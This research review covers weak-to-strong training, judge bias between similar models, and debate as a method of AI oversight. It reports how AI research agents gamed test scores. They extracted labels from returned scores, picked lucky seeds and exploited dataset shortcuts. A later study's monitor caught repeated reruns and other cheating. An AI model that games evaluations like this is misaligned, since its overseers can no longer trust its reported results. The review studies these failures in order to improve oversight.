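The student got 71.9% of items right when the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right. Those correct answers must have come from the student's own knowledge, so they are good evidence of elicitation. On the items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the strong model had failed even after training on correct labels. Goel and colleagues therefore attribute the student's 42.2% accuracy on these items largely to knowledge from the supervisor.

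A supervisor with different pretraining may have learned things that the strong model did not. If it has, the usual ceiling is too low, because a student could combine what both models learned and score above it. A PGR greater than 1 is therefore not proof of leakage.

Having a supervisor from the same family made little difference to how many of these items a student got right. The Llama student scored 41.7% with the Llama supervisor, 40.1% with Gemma and 39.6% with Qwen. All three students scored highest, between 44% and 50%, with phi-2, the only supervisor whose family included none of the students.

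Some of the 42.2% must be due to chance. When Goel and colleagues retrained models on a different half of the correct labels, about 11% of predictions flipped. They use this to explain the 12% in the group where both models were wrong, but random flips could account for much more of the 42.2%. The ceiling model gets about 14% of items wrong. If a second, equally accurate copy of it gave different answers on 11% of items, it would be right on half of those, or 5.5% of all items, and so correct about 40% of the first copy's mistakes without help from a supervisor.

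The same calculation casts doubt on the combined ceiling. Two such copies would have a combined ceiling 5.5 points above either one, but the supervisor adds only 2.9 points. The strong models may vary less from copy to copy than this, because the 11% figure covers supervisors as well as students. But without a second copy of the ceiling model, it is unclear how much knowledge the supervisors passed on.

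The student also makes limited use of the supervisor's knowledge. On the examples used for weak-to-strong training, the student correctly answered 59% of the items that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, and 56% of the items that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong. On new items the figures were 42.2% and 71.9%, so the student had largely returned to its own way of answering.

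### Judges that favour similar models

For the judging study, Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. All of these questions also make sense without the answer options. Each of 39 models answered them twice, once with the options and once in free text. Nine judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the reference answers. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

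All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This figure overstates the bias, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and remained significant for all nine.

In one case the bias reversed a ranking. A Qwen2.5 72B judge marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's free-text answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. When given multiple-choice options, the Llama model had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy is only a proxy for the quality of free-text answers, but both models faced the same questions.

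Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler kind of judge, which marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. Such a judge makes two kinds of error. It accepts wrong answers that it shares with the model, and it rejects correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. The error in the model's score is therefore

share of questions with the same wrong answer − share where the model is right and the judge wrong

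If these shares are 15% and 5%, the judge overrates the model by 10 points. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating matters for oversight, where the student is supposed to be better than its judge. Similarity to the judge would raise such a student's score, but the score could still be too low.

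Choosing a judge from another company is not a complete solution, since Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour similar models outside their own family. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also found dependence between models that went beyond their architecture and ancestry. Patterns of shared failure were associated with judges approving too many answers, and general measures of similarity captured this less well. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites a study in which using a panel of judges reduced their preference for their own outputs but did not eliminate it.

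A supervisor similar to the student therefore probably lowers the gain from training, while a similar judge raises the student's score. The worst case is an experiment that uses one model both to train the student and to grade it. The more that model resembles the student, the less the student may learn and the more its grade may overstate what it learned. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each judge's error rate on each model against ground truth, which would expose inflated grades.

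### Why disagreement can help the student

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student's remaining disagreement with its supervisor after training sets a minimum for its improvement. They call this disagreement the misfit. It is the average squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the supervisor's, and the bound is

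student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the errors are average squared differences from the truth. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6.

The proof is geometric and treats every possible model as a point. The squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their outputs. The student can reach only some of these points, and training on weak labels takes it to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. The proof assumes that the truth is also reachable and that the reachable set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

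The line from the student to the supervisor and the line from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step from the student towards the truth would also lead closer to the supervisor, but the student is already as close to the supervisor as it can be. If the angle is exactly 90 degrees, the squared distance from supervisor to truth equals the sum of the other two squared distances, by Pythagoras' theorem. If the angle is wider, it is larger than that sum. Subtracting the misfit from both sides gives the bound.

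The theorem requires:

- predictions that are numbers, with squared error as the loss;
- a convex set of reachable models, which is the case if training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features;
- a truth that the student can represent exactly;
- enough weakly labelled data for the student to find the best possible fit.

Charikar and colleagues relax the last two conditions in a second theorem, which adds error terms that shrink as the student gets stronger and the amount of data grows. In their experiments on artificial data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was roughly equal to the misfit.

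Language-model experiments usually break the first two conditions, because the tasks are yes-or-no questions and training changes the whole model. Later work extends the theory toward such experiments. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) covers classification with the usual cross-entropy loss, but its main result still requires convexity. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) requires neither convexity nor a student that can represent the truth. But its bound holds only on average over repeated training, and it contains a leftover term that can cancel the gain unless the term is small.

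The bound suggests why similar supervisors helped less in Goel and colleagues' study. A student that can reproduce all its supervisor's mistakes may end up with no misfit, and then the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. A student whose features do not fit those mistakes has to leave some of them out. But a student can still improve when its design is similar to its supervisor's. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which both choose from the same set of models, and the student can improve if their "shared resource" is limited enough to keep out the supervisor's error but not the useful signal.

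Disagreement is not always a good sign, because a student also disagrees with correct labels that it cannot represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the consequences for students that are linear models. In their basic case,

gain = supervisor's error that the student cannot represent − part of the truth that the student cannot represent

In two example situations, the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest mistakes.

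Li and Cai also prove that an experimenter cannot tell from predictions alone whether training helped. In one of their examples, the supervisors and students give the same outputs under two versions of the truth. Training on the first supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 in one version and increases it by 1 in the other. An experimenter therefore needs some correct labels to choose a supervisor reliably. Charikar and colleagues' selection rule, which picks the student with the smallest difference between supervisor error and misfit, needs them too. If those labels come from the test set, the choice leaks ground truth into the result.

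### Whether models' mistakes are growing more alike

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, another set of difficult tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to measure how similar each model was to those from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups on both benchmarks. It rose only slightly on the hardest questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

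Training data may matter more than architecture. The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models, possibly because developers use similar data for instruction tuning. CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. Two Falcon3 base models with different architectures were more alike, at 0.06, than the Falcon3 and Llama base models, which share an architecture.

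Kim and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and shared mistakes, even after accounting for which company made each model. Their largest dataset came from the same leaderboard, so it is not fully independent evidence, but the link also held among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

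*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) confirms that models from different developers share mistakes. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers may have been in the training data, so contamination was not the cause. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction, but the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at only 0.1 to 0.3.

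Tieman and Markou measured how differently 38 models from 20 providers construct their answers to open-ended prompts, by testing how well two models' answers compress together. Pairs that differed more shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest, averaging −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou estimated chance agreement separately for each question, so popular wrong options are unlikely to explain the association. Groups of five models chosen to differ in this way gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

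Neither of these studies tests whether mistakes become more alike as models improve. That trend could also arise without models converging, if progress removes each model's individual mistakes faster than the shared ones. Suppose two models are each wrong on 40% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 12%, while two better models are each wrong on 10% and give the same wrong answer on 6%. The better pair has half as many shared mistakes, but they make up 60% of each model's errors instead of 30%. If one of the better models supervised the other, it would have fewer mistakes to catch but would miss a larger proportion of them.

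Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and do not show that similarity causes the smaller training gains or the higher judge scores. A causal test would have to make a model less similar to its supervisor or judge without making it less capable, and they call this an open problem.

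## Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong research and its test labels

Test labels can influence decisions other than the choice of supervisor. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues published a study in which AI agents made a very large number of such decisions while developing new methods of weak-to-strong training. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best result from two human researchers. They had no labels in their workspace, but they could request a test score as often as they liked.

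### Nine agents and one score

The agents were nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment where it could write code, train models and analyse the results. They shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models from Alibaba. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap between the two was large, the supervisor did better than guessing, and a training run took less than two hours.

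All three tasks required choosing between two answers. Each also had a second, out-of-distribution test set of harder or different material, used to check whether a method worked beyond the kind of data it was developed on.

| Task | What the student decides | Training and ordinary test data | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
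| Maths | whether an answer is correct | problems from DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems, 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | whether a program is correct | easier problems from TACO | harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, such as training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about. Their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 on the same task in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000. Even without leakage, the comparison is uneven because the people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working time.

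The agents used true labels to decide which ideas to pursue and which versions to keep, but the methods themselves did not require them. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal features for a direction that seems to separate better replies from worse ones. It gives more weight to weak labels that agree with this direction, then adjusts the student until its preference stays the same when the two replies swap places. Other methods, with PGRs between 0.62 and 0.78, correct, filter or reweight the weak labels.

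### What a test score gives away

Wen and colleagues removed all training and test labels from the sandboxes. An agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which compared them with the true labels and returned a performance gap recovered (PGR) score. The agents therefore used the same test set to choose between methods and to measure the final result.

Each score also gives some information about the labels used to compute it. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the number of correct answers can take 1,001 values, so one score conveys at most about 10 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten scores convey at most about 100 bits, equivalent to a tenth of the labels, and a hundred scores could in principle convey nearly all of them.

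Some agents used the returned scores to work out the labels for the five test questions they were least sure about. This would have little direct effect. On a 1,000-question test, an agent guessing at those five would get about half right, so knowing the labels would add roughly a quarter of a percentage point. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 10 points, PGR would rise by 0.025.

Wen and colleagues report that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the agents' tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same tricks came back. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) uses this study as one of several examples. It counts the scoring program as a component of the research system because the agents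 optimise the score directly and the score may differ from the quality it is meant to measure.

### Picking the best seed

Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and two runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different students. In the most extreme case Wen and colleagues describe, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models and repeated the process.

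Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling is 80%, and a method produces students that score 72% on average, for a PGR of 0.2. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten students will score about 3 points above the mean on average. Reporting only that student raises the reported PGR to about 0.5, although the method is no better.

| Seeds tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Lead in points | Added to PGR |
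|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 | 0.65 |

Part of this lead may be real, because some seeds produce a student that is better on any questions. Other seeds are lucky and produce a student that happens to suit these particular questions. Suppose the real differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the luck has one of 1.6, for a combined standard deviation of 2. Real differences then account for 36% of the variance, so about 1.1 of the 3.1 points would remain on a fresh set of questions.

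The 1.1 points still come from ground truth, and testing the student on new questions would not reveal this. To reveal it, the experimenter would have to retrain the student with new seeds and report the average. Using the chosen student to train the next generation makes the problem worse, because its labels pass on an advantage that the experimenter could only have found with the ground-truth labels.

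Measurements from other automated searches suggest that the size of the effect varies a lot. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) retested reward functions for training agents on simple grid puzzles. On fresh seeds, the scores of the three finalists from an adaptive search fell from about 0.7 to between 0.5 and 0.6, while those of three from a random search rose slightly. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that had won a selection with newly written programs for the same idea, on 31 tasks with tabular data. The selected programs were only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate, and in one analysis a single task accounted for nearly all of the lead. A 0.4-point lead would add 0.04 to PGR if the performance gap were 10 points.

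Agents also seem to fall into this behaviour easily. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact describes a Claude agent that decided its hidden test score was mostly noise, then submitted more than ten near-copies of the same configuration in a row. A reader replied with a case in which Claude was limited to 20 submissions and told to aim for a good score on a separate, unseen test. Its last 13 submissions ran one algorithm with different seeds.

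Luck with seeds is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 0.23 to 0.97. With the invented figures above, the best student would have to beat the average by 7.4 points, which would take around 5,000 seeds in a single round. Repeated rounds could reach that margin sooner, and the real spread and gap may be different. But the method with a PGR of 0.93 combines the predictions of 16 seeds instead of picking one, so one lucky seed would make little difference. Choosing the method's other settings by test score could still have inflated the result.

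### Shortcuts in the datasets

The way a dataset is built can also reveal its labels. Wen and colleagues tried to prevent this. In the code task, for example, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty, so that a model could not predict the label from difficulty alone. They also collected programs from several language models so that one model's writing style would not reveal the label.

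The second precaution left a different clue, because the agents could still guess which model had written each program. They grouped the programs by probable author and found out which groups contained more correct ones. In the maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In the code task, they also wrote and ran tests, which showed directly whether a program worked.

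A high PGR obtained by running tests on programs is not evidence about weak-to-strong training, because the tests use neither the supervisor's labels nor the student's knowledge. Running tests is still a sensible way to check a program, and a human supervisor could do it too. Picking the most common answer also requires no answer key, but it helps only on problems that the models can usually solve, so it would fail on the problems for which people most need a method of oversight.

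Anthropic states that the researchers detected these shortcuts and disqualified the entries that used them. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the shortcuts, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. The researchers therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which seemed more resistant to shortcuts, and kept maths and code for testing the finished methods.

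The out-of-distribution tests did not reveal the shortcuts. Methods that exploited patterns in the maths and code data also scored well on the harder problems, presumably because those problems contained the same patterns. On the chat task, the reported PGR included out-of-distribution data. The agents received scores on that data throughout the search, so good results on it are weak evidence that a method generalises.

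### Transfer to new tasks

In a better test, the researchers applied two methods that the agents had developed on the chat task to maths and code. They could tune the settings but could not add or remove any part of a method. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

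The maths result is stronger evidence for the best method than the 0.97. Neither a seed that happened to suit the chat questions nor information about the chat labels would help with maths problems. Some ground truth may have influenced the result again if the researchers tuned the settings by PGR, but tuning a fixed method leaves less room for this than 800 hours of open-ended search. The known shortcuts in the maths and code data are also a smaller concern, since the agents developed these methods on a task without those shortcuts.

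The transfer results therefore make it likely that the agents found a real improvement over the human-tuned methods. But 0.97 is not a reliable estimate of how well the method would do elsewhere, since it scored only half as high on code. Both new tasks also used the same two Qwen models, so they could not show whether the method depended on something particular to that pair.

Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure on code to its heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, the answers the student gives before any training on the task. These were much less accurate on code than on maths. A method that uses the student's predictions to correct weak labels will introduce mistakes if those predictions are poor. This explanation does not involve leakage, because the student is meant to draw on its own knowledge.

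### The production trial

Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and data on which chat replies people find more helpful. The best of several configurations improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Some of that gain may also come from picking the best result.

Accounts of the trial differ on which method it tested. Anthropic says in its summary that the trial tested the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder reported in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the winning method had failed in production. But Wen and colleagues say the trial tested a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. If their more detailed account is right, nobody has shown whether the 0.97 method works on a production model.

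The tested method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong. It first asks the untrained student, in several wordings, which of two replies is better, and uses the strength and consistency of the student's preferences to judge the supervisor's labels. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the estimate with the improved student.

On the production data, the student's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this happened because they had the model choose A or B immediately. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. This explanation is plausible and resembles the one they gave for the failure on code, but they did not test it. The result would look much the same if the method had depended on features of the original dataset and the two Qwen models. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents'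 ideas tend to exploit such features.

### How the follow-up guarded its test data

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described a new set of automated experiments with much stricter protection. The agents, now running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. They submitted trained models instead of predictions. A separate program put the test questions to each model and returned only overall scores, so the agents never saw the questions and could not choose the answers themselves.

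The agents knew which public benchmarks the program used for scoring, but not that a particular additional benchmark would be the held-out test. Its data belonged to a separate user account, and the operating system blocked the agents' processes from reading it. Before each training run, an AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data. Approval applied only to that exact code, so an agent that edited it had to request approval again.

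Chen and colleagues used scores on the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods for two further checks. The benchmark was then no longer an untouched test of the chosen method, so they treated it as a validation set for that choice. The final test was Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. They did not use its results to select anything.

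After the experiments, an AI monitor searched the records of 1,601 attempts for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4% of attempts. Anthropic's summary links this monitoring to the label extraction and selective reporting in the earlier study. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

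In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a higher score. One of these reruns was the only confirmed case to reach the top three on its leaderboard. Hiding the test questions does not prevent this, because a rerun can score higher by chance. Honest selection also inflates scores, though by less. Chen and colleagues note that the best of roughly 150 scored methods is "biased upwards" even when no agent cheats.

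## Debate experiments in which the judge may know the answer

The judge in a debate experiment may know the correct answer beforehand or infer it from how the debaters behave. Either way, its accuracy after the debate is poor evidence of how well debate works.

### Stories hidden from the judge

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues tried to prevent the first problem by using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and covered only its science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s and are about 5,000 words long. The researchers kept questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of readers with 45 seconds did. Each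 question came with two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds. In each round, each debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked quotes as verified if they matched the text.

| What the judge saw | Language model's accuracy | People's accuracy |
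|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (naive baseline) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | – |

Debate closed about 63% of the gap between the model's naive baseline and its accuracy with the full story. For people, the comparison is less direct because they judged debates and consultancies on 47 questions, while the naive baseline came from 24 other questions. People's accuracy after debates between GPT-4 models stayed between 86% and 92% across several batches of questions, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a gain of 28 points.

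### What the naive baseline can detect

Khan and colleagues included the naive baseline partly to check for contamination. A model that had memorised the questions and answers, or could tell which option sounded right, would score above 50% without a debate. The model scored 48%, which is no better than guessing. Human judges scored 60%, probably because some options sounded more plausible than others, since the researchers chose stories that the judges were unlikely to have read and never used two questions about the same story.

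The baseline cannot detect a judge that recognises a story only after seeing a quote from it. The stories have been free online for years, so they were probably in the judge model's pretraining data. A question about a minor character may not be enough for the judge to recall the plot, but an exact sentence from the story is a much stronger cue. The judge could then answer from memory, and its accuracy would be wrongly attributed to the debate. This is an inference from how language models recall text, not a result of the experiment.

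Human judges who had almost certainly never read the stories reached 88% accuracy, so the debates contained enough evidence for a judge to answer most questions without recognising the story. Recognition could still distort a comparison between judge models, because a larger or newer model may remember more stories, but using newly written stories would rule this out.

Comparison with the baseline also cannot separate the effect of argument from the effect of evidence. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a judge without the text has less information than one who reads a debate about it. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same kind of hidden-text debate, assumes that the judge must decide solely on the quality of the arguments. An additional test by Khan and colleagues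 contradicts this, because their model judge was more accurate when it saw only the quotes than when it saw quotes and arguments together, and it did worst with arguments alone. The arguments helped the debater on the wrong side more than they helped the judge. In a survey, 81% of the human judges who responded also said they relied mostly on quotes.

Much of the rise from 48% to 76% therefore seems to come from giving the judge reliable extracts from the hidden text. This benefit would be legitimate in real cases where somebody can check the evidence, such as a dispute over what a document contains. But Kenton and colleagues, who reused the quote checker in their 2024 experiments, doubt that people supervising a superhuman system would have such a tool.

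### The advantage of arguing for the correct answer

Khan and colleagues also rated 20 debaters by Elo, the rating system used in chess, based on how often the judge sided with them. Debaters were more persuasive when assigned the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. The obvious explanation is that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, which is the idea Irving and colleagues built debate on.

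But the debaters had also been trained to be honest. Such a model may make vaguer claims or choose weaker quotes when it argues for an answer it knows to be false, even if nobody tells it that its side is wrong. The judge would not get this clue from a system that had learned to lie well, or from one that believed the wrong answer. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. both list honesty training as a limitation of their experiments.

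The most obvious sign is a debater that concedes. If the debater on the wrong side concedes in 10% of debates, and the judge is right in 70% of the rest, accuracy rises to 73% although debate itself has not improved. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because concessions were rare there. On other benchmarks, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, they could not stop the concessions by changing the prompt. Even on QuALITY, rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt caused concessions on a further 3% of questions.

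One result suggests that honesty training is not the whole explanation. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of several arguments in consultancy, selection helped the wrong side more and made the judge less accurate. They suggest that the models were initially poor at defending wrong answers and so had more room to improve. In debate, selection helped the correct side more. If reluctance to lie were the only source of the advantage, selection should have reduced it in debate too. A likely reason for the difference is that in debate, an opponent can quote the passage that refutes a wrong answer.

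However, selection is limited to arguments that an honesty-trained model already writes. Reinforcement learning through debate, which Kenton and colleagues studied in 2026, can change how the model argues.

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that the correct side had an advantage with all five debaters they tested, including on tasks without a hidden text. On those tasks, a judge that knows the answer would favour the correct debater whatever either debater wrote. The results are consistent with this, since the judge's decisions depended less on which models were debating when there was no hidden text.

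In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, which have no answer key. They first asked four models for their own views, and dropped any question on which rewording changed a model's answer. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given. However, a separate model, which was not told which model wrote each argument or what view that model held, rated arguments against the writer's own view as clearer and more relevant. The debate judge therefore did not simply favor the arguments that looked better in isolation.

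The judge chose the same side of a question in 78–86% of repeated trials, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's own beliefs mattered a lot. If the judge and debaters hold similar moral views, a debater that defends its own belief is usually defending the judge's belief as well, so the judge could favor that debater without detecting its sincerity.

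Cases where the debater's belief is false are more informative. Kenton and colleagues examined such cases in open debate, where one debater defends the answer its model would give and a copy of the same model defends the other. The model's own answer was wrong on 12% of questions with a hidden article and 16% of text questions without one. Without an opponent, the debater usually convinced the judge of its wrong answer. With an opponent, the judge caught many more of these mistakes, even though the opponent was a copy of the model that had chosen the wrong answer. This suggests that judges do not only pick up what debaters believe. Judges were still less accurate on these questions than on those the model got right, but the latter may also have been easier.

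### Why consultancy is a weak comparison

Debate experiments usually report how much more accurate the judge is with debate than with consultancy. The consultant defends the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge that always believed the consultant would score 50%, regardless of what it knew beforehand. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without making the judge more accurate than it would be on its own, because in a debate the judge never hears only the wrong side.

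Researchers can measure the size of this effect by recording what judges believe beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Debate's final lead |
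|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Rahman and colleagues highlight debate's 15.2-point lead over consultancy among judges with mainstream views. Debate improved their accuracy by only 6.9 points, while consultancy reduced it by 7.5. Sceptical judges gained about as much from debate, but debate's lead was much smaller among them because consultancy also improved their accuracy.

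The session counts imply that judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant had to defend the correct answer and 37% when it had to defend the wrong one. Of the judges who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue against it, only 49% kept it.

Letting the consultant choose its answer creates the opposite problem. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with OpenTrust, an imaginary protocol in which the judge believes whatever the model chooses to say. Current models usually choose the correct answer on tasks with an answer key, so OpenTrust would give excellent judge accuracy with no oversight. In their trial with school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time.

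They propose measuring how much a protocol rewards a model for telling the truth:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability it gives the false answer after the model argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and the model gains nothing by being truthful.

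In a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems, debate did better on this measure than the judge alone, and consultancy did worse. An experiment that compares debate only with consultancy may therefore be using a baseline that is worse than no help. The comparison with the judge alone is still necessary under the new measure, because a judge that already knows the answer gives a truthful model a high score under almost any protocol.

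### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues made that comparison across nine tasks in 2024. Three included an article that the judge could not see. Five were text questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, and one combined text with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models judged the text tasks.

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone: hidden article | Debate compared with the judge alone: no hidden article |
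|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same as the debaters | better | worse |

Debate beat consultancy on both groups of tasks, but on tasks without a hidden article it gave little or no advantage over asking the judge directly. The task with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, also showed no significant difference. On tasks with a hidden article, debate was still less effective than letting the judge read the article.

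Two of the three hidden-article tasks have their own weaknesses. BoolQ asks about facts from Wikipedia, many of which the judge probably knows. In the GPQA task, which uses very hard science questions, the hidden article is an expert's explanation of the correct answer. A debater on the correct side can quote that explanation, and a verified quote may come close to revealing the answer.

Khan and colleagues had already found that debate helped little when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate beat simpler ways of asking the model on only one of ten benchmarks. A weaker judge, Claude 2, did not benefit from GPT-4's debates on MMLU either. Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge that can solve the problem may ignore the debate. When they tried GPQA, which GPT-4 found very hard, the debaters seemed to know too little to make a persuasive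 case. An informative task therefore has to be too hard for the judge but not for the debaters.

The weak results may have causes other than prior knowledge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them to answer questions directly. The researchers examined 12 logic questions that their strongest judge got wrong after a debate. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the debater on the correct side had pointed out the flaw.

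Elasky and colleagues found larger gains without hiding any information. In their debates, a proposer model writes and defends a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree. The judge then marks the solution as right or wrong. In the consultancy they used for comparison, the proposer also defends its own solution, so it never has to argue for an answer it would not have chosen. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

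| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve | Debate's gain in macro-F1 | Correct verdicts the judge had checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | 65% | +14.0 points | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | visual logic puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | visual logic puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 31% |
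| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The three successful pairings met both conditions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken.

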